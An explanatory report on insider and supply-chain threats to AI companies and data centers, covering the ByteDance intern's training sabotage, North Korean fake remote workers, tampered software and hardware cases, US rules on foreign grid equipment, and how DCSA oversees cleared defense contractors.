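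In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" about the risk of Chinese infiltration. He shared it with some board members after an outsider had hacked the company. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to all its staff, but critics who consider the company too open object to that broad access as well.

Tighter access also has drawbacks. AI companies recruit many people from universities, where researchers discuss their work freely, and an engineer who can read a colleague's code can fix or reuse it. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". That is his view of their incentives, and nobody has measured how much the controls would slow work down.

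### The ByteDance intern

The closest known case to insider sabotage of AI training happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model.

The intern was a doctoral student on a team in ByteDance's commercial technology division and had authorized access to the computers the team used to train its models. ByteDance said that he disrupted colleagues' training jobs in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team divided its resources. AI researchers often clash over scarce computing power, so the alleged motive is believable.

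ByteDance dismissed him in August and said nothing publicly until rumors spread on Chinese social media two months later. In its statement, the company didn't explain how it had traced the interference. According to the rumors, he had disrupted more than 8,000 GPUs and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and main language models were unaffected.

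In November 2024 ByteDance sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. It said he had repeatedly denied responsibility and blamed other interns. The sum is a better guide to the damage than the rumors, but nearly all the public detail comes from ByteDance, which had reasons both to play down the damage to reassure investors and to claim enough of it to justify a lawsuit.

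If the company's account is right, the sabotage wasted computing time and weeks of research but left the machines intact. Colleagues whose models kept failing would first have suspected their own code, because training runs often fail for innocent reasons. A more patient saboteur with the same access could be much harder to notice.

### Sabotage in other industries

Two American convictions show how much a single technical employee can disrupt. Davis Lu was a software developer in Ohio for Eaton, a power equipment maker. According to the Justice Department, a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and his access to company systems. He planted malicious code that crashed servers in August 2019. When the company suspended him that September, more of his code locked out thousands of users around the world.

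Eaton's engineers found the code while investigating the crashes and traced it to Lu's account. The Justice Department put the loss at hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August. His sentence was about four times as long as Ding's, for a crime that lost Eaton money and time but gave nothing to a competitor.

Sudhish Ramesh was a former insider who used knowledge from his job at Cisco, the network equipment company, to damage its systems. He resigned in April 2018, and five months later he got into Cisco's cloud systems and deleted 456 virtual machines, which are software versions of computers. Cisco noticed because its Webex Teams service failed. More than 16,000 accounts stopped working for up to two weeks, and the company spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded over $1 million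 to customers. Ramesh pleaded guilty and was sentenced to two years in prison in December 2020.

Physical sabotage can cost far more. On August 5, 2014, somebody deliberately damaged the main steam turbine of Doel 4, a nuclear reactor near Antwerp in Belgium. Automatic protection shut the turbine down, and staff then found signs of tampering. The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the incident released no radiation. Investigators suspected an insider because the damage required access to a restricted area and some knowledge of the equipment.

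The reactor stayed offline for more than four months, until December 19, and estimates of the cost exceeded €100 million. No court has convicted anyone, and the public still doesn't know who did it or why, even though only a limited group of people could have done it, police took the case seriously, and the site had far tighter security than an ordinary factory.

The saboteur at Doel stopped a reactor by damaging conventional machinery, without having to touch the reactor itself. Similar damage could stop an AI data center. The comparison has limits, because a nuclear plant has one main turbine per reactor, while a large data center campus usually spreads its power and cooling over many units.

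There is no well-established public case of an insider sabotaging the power, cooling or chips of an AI data center. That is weak evidence that the risk is low, because the largest campuses are only a few years old and an operator could easily call such an incident an equipment failure. It is also a reason to be cautious about claims that such sabotage is already common.

### North Korean workers with false identities

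North Korea has gotten large numbers of its workers hired at American companies without recruiting any existing employees. The workers apply for remote technical jobs under stolen or invented identities. Accomplices in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them running, so the workers seem to be in the country. The scheme is mostly meant to earn money for the North Korean government.

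The official figures come from individual prosecutions and may count some victims more than once, so they can't be added up into a national total. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who hosted laptops at her home, helped workers get jobs at 309 US companies and earn more than $17 million. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. The Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected laptop sites in 16 states in June 2025, and in November it announced five guilty pleas in schemes that had affected more than 136 US companies.

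In one of the schemes, according to the Justice Department, an overseas participant accessed files, including export-controlled technical data, at a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment in early 2024. The false employee got in even though the contractor had security obligations that most AI companies don't have.

KnowBe4, a Florida company that trains other companies' staff in security, caught a worker much earlier. In 2024 it hired a software engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American. When the new employee's laptop began loading malicious software, the company's monitoring detected it and staff cut the machine off. KnowBe4 said it lost no data, and it gave its evidence to the FBI.

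In January 2025 the FBI warned that some North Korean workers had gone beyond earning wages, copying their employers' code and demanding money after being found out. AI has also made the deception easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers with limited skills had used its Claude models to pass interviews and do the work.

RAND's experts rated placing a candidate in a job as less promising for an ordinary state operation than bribing someone who already works there. North Korea's record suggests that getting hired is easier than most people assumed, at least for remote jobs. A remote hire would still need to gain access to the model weights, and couldn't physically reach equipment such as electrical transformers. But such a scheme could place a contractor who manages a data center's software from home.

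### What studies of saboteurs found

The best-known study of insider saboteurs is *Insider Threat Study* (2005), by the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security center at Carnegie Mellon University. It examined 49 attacks on computer systems in critical infrastructure sectors between 1996 and 2002. The researchers used case files and interviews to reconstruct what each attacker did and what happened beforehand.

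About 86% of the attackers were technical staff, and most had received administrator or similar privileges when they were hired. But 59% were former employees when they attacked. The usual motive was revenge, typically after a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute with a manager. About 80% had worried people at work, for example by arguing or being absent without explanation. Employers still tended to discover the attack only when a system failed.

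Lu and Ramesh fit parts of this pattern well, and so does the ByteDance intern if the company's account is true. Ding doesn't fit it. He was building a career and a company, and nothing in the public record suggests he wanted to hurt Google, so an employer that looked only for angry people would have missed him.

In 2006, CERT researchers and colleagues compared 30 cases of computer sabotage with nine of espionage. The two groups had much in common, including stressful events before the act, visible warning signs and employers who failed to respond. Nine spies is a very small sample, and the researchers chose cases with enough information to analyze, so the study probably overrepresents people who behaved conspicuously.

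A 2013 study of about 120 insider cases by Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, the forerunner of NPSA, found that only about 5% were physical or electronic sabotage, while nearly half were unauthorized disclosure of information. About 76% of the insiders had acted on their own initiative. Another 15% had been honest employees until an outsider recruited or exploited them, and just 6% had joined to do harm. Money was a much more common motive than revenge, which is unsurprising because most of the cases were not sabotage.

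These proportions suggest that checks at hiring miss most future insiders and that foreign recruitment accounts for a minority of cases, though these may be the most damaging. CERT's more recent *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (2022) draws on more than 3,000 incidents and still advises employers to respond to disruptive behavior and deal with problems at work before they grow.

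All three studies are limited to insiders whose acts were discovered. They omit anyone who copied files for a foreign service without being caught, or whose sabotage was mistaken for a pump failure. Most of the cases also predate today's AI companies, and none of the studies shows how a saboteur at a gigawatt data center campus would behave.

The warning signs predict sabotage much less well than the 80% figure suggests. Suppose a site has 3,000 workers and one of them is planning sabotage. If 5% of the honest workers also argue with managers or miss shifts, the employer has about 150 people to worry about, and there is a one in five chance that the saboteur isn't among them.

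## How can equipment and suppliers be used against a data center?

Employers can at least notice when a worker starts quarreling or missing shifts. A pump controller in a sealed crate gives them much less to go on. Worries about suppliers also cover four different risks, which public debate often lumps together as the problem of foreign-made parts:

- Someone alters a part on purpose, in the factory, in transit or through its software, so that it later spies, fails or does damage.
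- A maker leaves in a flaw through carelessness. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Attackers can also find and use such flaws.
- A supplier has remote or physical access to equipment after the sale. Reuters reported in 2025 that someone in China had disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere the previous November. Inverters convert the current from solar panels and batteries into the kind the grid uses. The cause seems to have been a quarrel between two suppliers, not an attack on the grid.
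- A rival state delays or withholds a part. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, and Honda cut car production in North America because it ran short of simple chips.

A remedy for one of these risks can be useless against another. Stockpiling spare controllers protects an owner if China stops exporting them, but not if the spares have the same hidden fault as the originals. Cutting a supplier's remote connection helps regardless of which country the supplier is in. Buying from an ally reduces the chance that a hostile government can order the maker to tamper with a product or withhold it, but the product can still contain programming mistakes.

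### From the chips to the contractors

The table shows who usually makes and checks the main supplies. Only the replacement times for transformers come from published figures. The others are rough judgments, because replacement time depends heavily on which spares the owner has in stock.

| Supply | Who makes it | Who usually checks it | Getting a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia and a few rivals design them, and factories mostly in Taiwan make them | The designer and the server builder | Immediate from spares, but a whole hall has to wait for new production |
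| Server management chips and firmware | A few specialist firms | The server builder and the largest cloud companies | Hours or days for clean firmware, longer if the chip itself is suspect |
| Network switches and optical modules | American brands, with many parts from China | The brand and the buyer | Immediate from spares, perhaps months for a large batch |
| Cooling and power controls | A small group of vendors | The vendor and the contractor that starts up the site | Days from spares, much longer if every unit has the same fault |
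| Large transformers | A few factories in the US and abroad | The factory and the buyer's engineers | About two to more than four years for a new order |
| Software | Companies and volunteers | The company, or for free software sometimes hardly anyone | Hours to remove a bad version, weeks to check what it touched |
| Construction and maintenance | Contractors and their subcontractors | Mostly the contractors themselves | Minutes to cancel a badge, weeks or months to replace a firm that knows the site |

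The most obvious risk with AI chips is that deliveries could be withheld. The most detailed public study of these supplies is *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI. They calculated that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could already make large numbers of AI chips at its Arizona factory. But almost all of its packaging, the step that joins the chips to one another and to their memory, still took place in Taiwan. A Chinese invasion or blockade could therefore stop deliveries of new chips. A data center that already had its chips would keep running, though it would slowly use up its spares.

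Each server board also carries a small management chip that monitors temperature and power, and keeps working when the server is off. The chip runs on firmware, the basic software built into a device. Anyone who controls the chip has unusual power over the server, and Harris and Harris say that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's supply. They expect China to try to infiltrate ASPEED, but give no public evidence that it has succeeded. The better documented problem is a careless flaw in server management software from AMI, an American company based in Georgia that supplies many server makers. CISA warned in June 2025 that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

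Among makers of network equipment, the American Security Project names Innolight, a Chinese maker of the optical modules that turn electrical signals into light, and Victory Giant, a Chinese maker of circuit boards. Government approval of a device does not prove that it is safe. According to mobilenet.cz's *Konec „Made in China“ v amerických sítích?* (2026), which cites Reuters, Chinese laboratories test up to 75% of the electronics bound for the American market, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is moving to ban them from doing so. But these tests mostly concern radio emissions, so an American laboratory running them would be no more likely to find a hidden function.

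Buyers know least about the equipment that keeps the building running. The American Security Project reports that power distribution units, cooling controllers, building management systems and fire-suppression controls come from a few vendors whose own suppliers are hard to trace. American companies have also begun to buy liquid cooling parts from China. A contractor who starts up a cooling system checks that the pumps run and the valves close, which reveals little about the code in the controller. Harris and Harris found, however, that the supply of industrial controllers is more varied than that of server management chips.

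In November 2023, hackers from Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into a Unitronics controller at a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced the system into manual operation. They chose Unitronics products because the company was Israeli, so the utility became a target by using equipment from a supplier in a friendly country.

Software is the quickest supply to replace but among the hardest to check. AI companies rely on thousands of free programs, many of them maintained by a few volunteers. A cybersecurity specialist told Harris and Harris about several cases in which software used by leading AI laboratories had been compromised, some by foreign intelligence services and some by accident, but did not identify the cases. Removing a compromised version may take an afternoon, but the owner then has to work out what it did while installed.

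When the brothers toured a data center with former special forces soldiers, the soldiers asked who made the fire alarms and who constructed the building. These were sensible questions, because a fire alarm technician needs to enter nearly every room, and the firm that installed a control system often keeps its drawings and some of its passwords. A contractor can therefore introduce two of the four risks at once, through the parts it installs and the access it keeps.

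### Transformers and the longest waits

Transformers are the clearest example of how a shortage can turn ordinary damage into a long closure. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*, which uses data from 2023 and 2024, says in one place that delivery times have grown from under a year to more than four years, and in another that they exceed two years. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. The wait depends on voltage, size and maker, so differing estimates can all be correct.

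Waiting for a new order is also the worst case, since an owner may have a spare, borrow one from a utility or take a unit intended for another building. Amazon, with many sites under construction, has more of these options than a small company with one campus. Harris and Harris add that special government powers could shorten the wait considerably, presumably by moving an important site up the queue.

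The institute also says that China produces over 70% of the world's transformer steel and that only two American plants can make the large transformers needed for defense-critical data centers. The steel figure is a share of world production, most of which China uses itself, not a share of the steel in American transformers. If China stopped exporting, buyers elsewhere would compete for a small remainder.

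Sites that generate their own power also face a long wait for equipment. Gas turbines were sold out across the market when the brothers wrote in April 2025, and energy specialists told them that a new gas plant of several hundred megawatts took five to seven years. The specialists thought it could take just over two years without the permitting and supply problems.

The brothers predict that waits for Chinese generators and transformers will "lengthen mysteriously" as China quietly sends equipment to its own data centers. That could happen, but waits also lengthen when American companies order more equipment than factories can build, which is already happening. The brothers concede that the two would look alike. Longer waits are therefore poor evidence that China is deliberately delaying shipments, unless buyers in other countries are getting the same equipment on time.

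### Can $20,000 disable a $2 billion data center?

The Gladstone study became famous for a claim about a physical strike, not a tampered part. The claim is relevant to suppliers because the damage would be long-lasting mainly if replacements were hard to get.

The brothers spent 12 months on the study and interviewed over 100 specialists. These included former special forces soldiers, intelligence professionals, researchers and executives at leading AI companies, former government hackers, data center builders, constitutional lawyers and export control experts. In November 2024 they visited a data center that housed AI equipment for one of the largest cloud companies. Former soldiers and intelligence staff went with them and assessed its security.

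One of the soldiers estimated that a strike could destroy a key component for "under 20k" if the attacker already had the necessary parts. When the brothers asked the site's head of security how long a recovery would take, he replied, "A year? Six months at least." Those two remarks are the basis for the claim that $20,000 could put a $2 billion site out of service for six months to a year. Elsewhere in the study, the brothers give the budget as $20,000 to $30,000.

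In the public version, the brothers blacked out the method, the component, part of the security chief's answer and a whole footnote to it. They also changed the length of the blacked-out passages so readers can't use it to guess the missing words. The secrecy is reasonable if the weakness is real, but it means outside engineers can't check whether the component has a backup, whether its loss would stop the whole site or one hall, whether spares exist, or whether other data centers have the same weakness.

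Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the brothers had circulated an unredacted version of the study inside the White House. They also told him about two earlier attacks on unnamed companies. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from an AI data center. The other targeted a single component and would have shut down a similar site for months if it had succeeded. Nobody has published evidence that would let others confirm either attack. OpenAI told Perrigo that the study's claims about AI companies' security appeared outdated.

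The damage from a $20,000 attack on a $2 billion data center is better measured by the cost of leaving the site idle than by its full price, because the building and nearly all the chips would survive. On Epoch AI's estimates for gigawatt campuses, a year of idleness costs a little over a fifth of the price of building the site. For a $2 billion site, that is about $215 million for six months or $430 million for a year, before repairs. The owner would lose about 11,000 to 22,000 times what the attacker spent, compared with 100,000 times if the whole site were destroyed.

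Even the lower ratio leaves out most of the attacker's costs. The $20,000 doesn't seem to include the training that let a former soldier spot the weakness, or the time spent studying the site. The ratio also assumes that the first attempt succeeds. If only one attempt in ten worked, the attacker would pay for ten attempts, and each failure would warn the owner.

The ratio shows that lack of money wouldn't stop many people, though defenders sometimes assume that only a state could afford to disable a site this expensive. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is, and in any industry many cheap, damaging attacks are possible but don't happen often.

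It is more useful for an owner to compare the loss with the price of preventing it. The brothers call the weakness "easily fixed", and a soldier told them that simple, cheap additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack. If those additions cost $1 million and a successful attack caused a loss of at least $215 million, they would pay for themselves by lowering the chance that the attack ever succeeds by about half a percentage point. That is a good reason to make the fix, even for someone who suspects that the brothers exaggerated.

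The claim warrants some suspicion because Gladstone advises the US government on AI security and benefits when officials take the danger seriously. Gladstone also says in the study that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, but does not publish the proof. Still, the Gulf strikes have since shown that physical damage can keep data centers out of service for more than seven months. That makes the claimed length of the outage more believable than the claimed price, which rests on one man's word.

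### Has anyone done this before?

The strongest evidence that a state can alter hardware and get it to a chosen enemy comes from Lebanon. On September 17, 2024, thousands of sabotaged pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded at almost the same time. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged that November that he had approved the operation.

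The pager attack is a weaker guide to how someone might sabotage a data center. According to press accounts, Israeli intelligence had set up front companies to make and sell the pagers. It would be much harder to do the same with transformers or Nvidia servers. Israel also wanted to injure the people who carried the devices, whereas a saboteur at a data center would more likely want a quiet failure that looked like a defect.

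Hackers got into the system that SolarWinds, a Texas software company, used to build its network management software, and added malicious code to updates released in 2020. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers then broke further into about nine federal agencies and 100 companies. The government's own defenses missed the operation for months, until FireEye, a security firm that was also a victim, exposed it that December. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. As far as anyone knows, the hackers only spied and didn't destroy anything. But they had gotten into a program that manages other machines, and AI data centers run many programs of that kind.

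The tampering with XZ Utils is just as certain, although nobody has publicly identified who did it. XZ Utils is a free compression program found in most versions of Linux, the operating system that runs nearly all AI servers. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping its overworked volunteer maintainer, gained the authority to publish new versions and then hid a back door in two of them. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a machine took about half a second longer than it should and traced the delay to the new code. He caught it before it reached most of the systems that would have used it. The patience of the operation suggests that a state was behind it. Defenders may need a lot of luck to catch such tampering, since a half-second delay is easy to ignore.

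A 2018 claim by Bloomberg Businessweek remains unproven. Citing 17 unnamed sources, the magazine said in "The Big Hack" that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on server boards from the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued unusually detailed denials, the Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them, and investigators hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the article and published a longer version in 2021. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board, which should have been possible if so many companies had them.

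The claim may still be true, but it shouldn't count as a precedent. There is better evidence that the United States has added spying tools to computer hardware. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe NSA staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, adding surveillance tools and sending the equipment on to the buyers.

Together, these cases make it plausible that someone could sabotage a data center through a tampered part, though none of them involved doing so. The two software cases are closest to what an AI company should expect, because an attacker can alter a program from abroad and reach thousands of customers with one change.

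### What have inspectors found in foreign power equipment?

Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts who take apart grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese solar inverters and batteries. Such a device could let someone bypass the owner's firewall. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and didn't name the manufacturers or say how many units were involved. An undocumented radio also doesn't prove that anyone planned to misuse it, because manufacturers sometimes buy one circuit board for several products and leave unused parts on it.

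The evidence on transformers is weaker. Harris and Harris write that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors, and that someone is "known" to have put back-door electronics into Chinese-made transformers. Their source for the second claim is a Christian Broadcasting Network news story. In 2019 federal officials diverted a Chinese-made transformer to the Sandia laboratory, but the government has never published the findings. Officials may have a good reason for secrecy, but without the findings the claim remains an allegation.

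The government also published no case of sabotage when it acted against foreign equipment in 2026. Money.it's *Cosa c'è dietro lo stop di Trump agli inverter stranieri* summarizes the federal agencies' findings on inverters, which describe what foreign actors could do, such as switching the devices off remotely or collecting data. These findings are a reasonable basis for caution, because the remote connections exist and somebody has already used them to disable equipment, but they aren't evidence that a state has planted anything.

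### US rules on foreign parts

No general federal rule governs foreign parts in AI data centers. Since 2020 the government has refused to contract with companies that rely on equipment from Huawei or ZTE, two Chinese telecom companies, which affects any cloud company with federal customers. Several newer measures affect data centers indirectly.

On July 22, 2026, the FCC voted to bar sales of devices that contain Huawei parts capable of processing data, according to CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms*. Earlier rules had blocked new Huawei products but allowed other companies' products that contained Huawei parts. The FCC is also considering rules that would in effect force Chinese telecom companies to close their data centers in the United States. Those rules would cover who runs a data center and what it connects to, so they would not affect the parts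 used in an American company's data centers.

Six days later the FCC stopped approving new models of foreign-made inverters with remote connections. Owners could keep their inverters, and previously approved models could stay on sale. In August the commission shortened the list of affected inverters but made the rules stricter for the rest, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (2026). pv magazine's *US updates foreign inverter ban to include wired devices* (2026) reports that the restrictions now cover wired as well as wireless connections. They matter to AI sites with large batteries, such as Colossus 2, because batteries need inverters too.

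President Trump went further on August 26, when he declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, meaning the power plants and high-voltage lines that supply the grid. He cited the growth of AI and data centers among his reasons. The order lets the Energy Department block a purchase or installation only if it finds that the equipment has ties to a covered foreign country or company and poses an undue risk, such as sabotage or a cut in supply. National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026) gives December 24, 2026, as the deadline for the detailed rules.

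The order also covers equipment already in service, which the department could tell an owner to isolate, disconnect or remove. A second article, National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026), questions whether the emergency law behind the order lets the government do this when an American utility owns the equipment outright. It also notes that a similar 2020 order led to one main prohibition, which the Biden administration revoked in 2021. Companies planning a site for decades of use may be unsure how long the new rules will remain in force.

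The executive order leaves out local distribution and transmission below 69 kilovolts, according to Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026). It might cover a data center campus's own high-voltage substation, depending on the detailed rules, but it almost certainly doesn't cover the controllers that run pumps and chillers inside the building. The government could therefore end up checking a utility's transformer while nobody checks a similar one owned by the data center.

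### Would other suppliers be safer?

Manufacturers of electrical equipment support the order, and many would sell more if Chinese competitors left the market. Their trade association says it wants to work with the administration on a secure grid. But *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* (Walton, 2026) reports that manufacturers also said the origin of software and digital products can be hard to determine. An American controller may run code written by programmers in several countries, and its maker may not know who they all are.

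The cost of switching suppliers depends on how much of the market a rival already holds. Chinese companies had almost 50% of the American inverter market in 2024 and 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures reported by Money.it. *US ban on Chinese inverters would harm local power industry, firms warn* (Xu, 2026) describes companies' objections to a ban. These companies have money at stake, but their basic point is hard to dispute, because buyers who lose almost half their supply will pay more or wait longer until other factories catch up. Wood Mackenzie expects that by the end of 2027 announced American factories could make over 100 gigawatts of inverters and similar equipment a year, though at higher prices at first. Transformers would probably take longer, and Harris and Harris say moving the critical supplies to America or its allies would take years.

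A rule meant to reduce the risk of tampering could also lead China to retaliate by withholding supplies, which officials fear too. Zhou (2026), in *Small Agency, Big Reach*, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that the US government is pacing its restrictions because it still needs Chinese rare earths and optical modules. This is one commentator's reading of American policy, but it fits what happened with Nexperia.

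Switching suppliers can also leave the original problem in place. Some of the inverters that Chinese-based companies supplied to the United States over the past decade came from factories in Southeast Asia, so a rule based on the country of assembly would have missed them. Buying from American companies would not remove the risk either, since SolarWinds, CrowdStrike and AMI are all American. If the government approved only two or three makers of a controller, a single flaw could affect most of the country's AI sites.

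A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defense is to control everything from the mine to the final installation. No AI company could build a campus that way in under two years, and perhaps no country could. The standard is useful mainly for showing that a buyer who switches from one foreign factory to another gets only slightly closer to a guaranteed defense.

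Switching to a supplier outside China can still help, because China's intelligence law obliges Chinese companies to help its security services, and a foreign supplier is harder for Beijing to command. The case for switching is strongest where one supplier dominates, the part controls many machines, and a replacement takes a long time. Server management chips meet the first two conditions, and large transformers meet the third. For an ordinary pump, it may be enough to disconnect the maker's remote access and test a sample before use.

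The simplest protection against delay is a spare. Suppose a large transformer costs $10 million and losing it would idle a tenth of a one-gigawatt campus. On Epoch AI's figures, the idle equipment would cost about $2.3 million a day, so the spare would pay for itself in less than five days. But spares all come from the same few factories, so if every campus ordered one, everyone else would wait longer.

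## How do US agencies watch for threats to defense contractors?

Defense contractors also have to worry about bribed employees and suspect suppliers, and the US government has overseen their security for decades. It does this mainly through the National Industrial Security Program, which an executive order created in 1993 to replace separate schemes at different agencies. Contractors must follow Part 117 of the defense regulations, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is available on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules.

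The program exists to protect classified information, and nearly every duty in the rule serves that purpose. DCSA runs most of it and oversees more than 10,000 companies, according to DVIDS, the military's news service. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined DCSA's work in April 2026. Its report, *Industrial Security* (2026), counts more than 12,500 cleared sites and estimates that DCSA covers 90 to 95% of the government's classified contracts.

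### How a company gets a clearance

A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company may have access to classified information up to a certain level. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and the company must need the access for government work, so it can't apply just because it wants better security. It must also be organized under US law and have a record of honest dealing.

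The company signs a security agreement and names a senior manager accountable for security, a facility security officer who runs it day to day, and an insider threat official. All three need personal clearances at the same level as the company's. In a small firm, one person may hold more than one of these jobs.

DCSA also examines foreign ownership, control or influence. The company discloses its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income, and DCSA considers whether a foreign interest has the power, used or not, to steer the company in a way that exposes secrets or harms classified work.

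A company with foreign owners can still get a clearance if it accepts conditions. If a foreign investor has a minority stake and no right to a board seat, a board resolution may be enough. A foreign owner with full control may have to hand nearly all of its voting power to government-approved American citizens.

The company must report later changes in ownership, but industry representatives told GAO that a change can take a year to get through DCSA's database, which accepts only one change at a time from each site. DCSA could therefore have outdated information about who owns a contractor.

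### Who must be vetted?

Employees need clearances only if their work gives them access to classified information, and companies must keep the number of cleared employees as low as they reasonably can. With rare exceptions, only US citizens qualify. The employee fills in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, finances, drug use and criminal history. DCSA investigates the answers and decides whether to grant the clearance. A cleared employee may see only the classified information that the job requires.

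The rule defines access as the "ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". A cleaner who could overhear a secret briefing may therefore need a clearance or an escort, but a technician who never sees or hears anything classified needs neither, even if they could wreck the building's cooling.

Vetting now continues after an employee receives a clearance. Automated checks look for new arrests, debts and other warning signs, and DCSA has moved to replace periodic reinvestigations of contractors with questionnaire updates every five years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026). This partly addresses the risk that an employee changes after being hired, but database checks won't reveal a grudge or a secret job offer. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that contractors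 have pressed DCSA for figures on how it handles and resolves the alerts.

### The insider threat program and the duty to report

A cleared contractor's insider threat program must combine information from across the company, such as personnel files and door records. The company must train cleared employees to recognize insider threats before they get access and every year afterward. It must also monitor what people do on its classified computer systems, but the rule doesn't require the same monitoring on the system that runs the air conditioning.

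Contractors have to report a wide range of events, mostly to DCSA:

| What the contractor learns | Who it must tell |
|---|---|
| Actual, probable or possible espionage, sabotage or terrorism at any of its sites | The nearest FBI field office, in writing, with a copy to DCSA |
| A suspicious contact with a cleared employee | DCSA |
| Adverse information about a cleared employee, including signs of an insider threat | DCSA |
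| A change in ownership or key managers | DCSA |
| Loss or suspected compromise of classified information | DCSA |

Cleared contractors are supposed to report adverse information about their employees, not rumors, and firing an employee doesn't end that duty. A cleared company therefore can't lawfully fire a suspected spy and keep quiet, as an ordinary employer often can. DCSA's *32 CFR Part 117 NISPOM Rule* explains that cleared employees must themselves report unofficial foreign travel and get approval for it in advance.

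DCSA checks all this through in-person and remote security reviews. Its representatives look at the company's procedures, training and access records, while computer specialists examine any classified systems. They rate the company and set deadlines for fixing what they find, and a company with serious problems can lose its clearance. Each company must also inspect itself every year, and its senior manager has to certify the result in writing.

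### From a suspicious email to the FBI

Suppose an engineer who designs radar at a cleared company gets an email from an unfamiliar consulting firm abroad, offering her $500 to talk about her field for an hour. Although she hasn't told the firm anything and the offer may be honest, she tells the facility security officer, who sends DCSA a suspicious contact report.

DCSA's local representative and counterintelligence staff can then check who is behind the firm and whether it has approached anyone else. If six radar engineers at other companies have reported the same offer, DCSA can see a pattern that no single employer could. This is probably the best argument for sending the reports to one agency. DCSA can warn the companies, or it may conclude that the offer was harmless.

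The FBI, not DCSA, runs any criminal investigation. A 1994 law requires federal agencies to tell the FBI immediately if classified information may have gone to a foreign power, and DCSA can also refer a case in which nothing has leaked but the sender appears to be an intelligence officer. The FBI then decides, within its own legal limits, whether to investigate who sent the email and whether anyone committed a crime. DCSA still has to decide whether the engineer should keep her clearance and whether the company is protecting its secrets.

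If the engineer had already taken the money and handed over a drawing, the company would itself have to write to the FBI rather than leave the matter to DCSA.

The case against John Murray Rowe Jr. began with his employer's suspicions. Rowe had worked for nearly 40 years as a test engineer for several cleared contractors. According to the Justice Department, he committed security violations and asked whether he could get a Russian security clearance. His employer identified him as a potential insider threat and dismissed him. An FBI employee posing as a Russian agent then met him in March 2020, and Rowe later disclosed classified information in their emails. He pleaded guilty to attempted espionage.

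There is no public figure for how many of DCSA's reports become FBI cases. A DCSA official named Redding said the FBI opens an espionage case every 12 hours on average, according to Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*. That would be about 730 cases a year, but those cases can come from tips, foreign governments or the FBI's own work as well as from contractors.

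### What DCSA's figures measure

In September 2026, DCSA published its annual report on foreign attempts to get technology from cleared companies and universities. In fiscal 2025, DCSA received more than 22,000 suspicious contact reports and identified about 2,900 incidents in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology. The year before, it received about 32,000 reports and identified more than 2,700 incidents. The share of reports that led to an identified incident therefore rose from about 8% to about 13%.

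Almost all of the rise in this percentage comes from the fall in reports, so it does not necessarily mean that DCSA or the contractors had become better at spotting spies. If contractors had sent in 32,000 reports again, 2,900 incidents would have been only 9% of them. Contractors may have stopped reporting junk mail, which would be an improvement, or they may have missed or ignored more real approaches.

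DCSA officials also count reports differently. ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025) quotes the agency's director as calling 3,000 to 4,000 of the earlier year's reports serious, while Redding said 4,000 or 5,000 are credible in a typical year.

| Count | Reports | What DCSA counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual figures, fiscal 2024 | About 32,000 | More than 2,700 identified incidents | About 8% |
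| Director, August 2025 | More than 32,000 | 3,000 to 4,000 "serious" reports | 9 to 13% |
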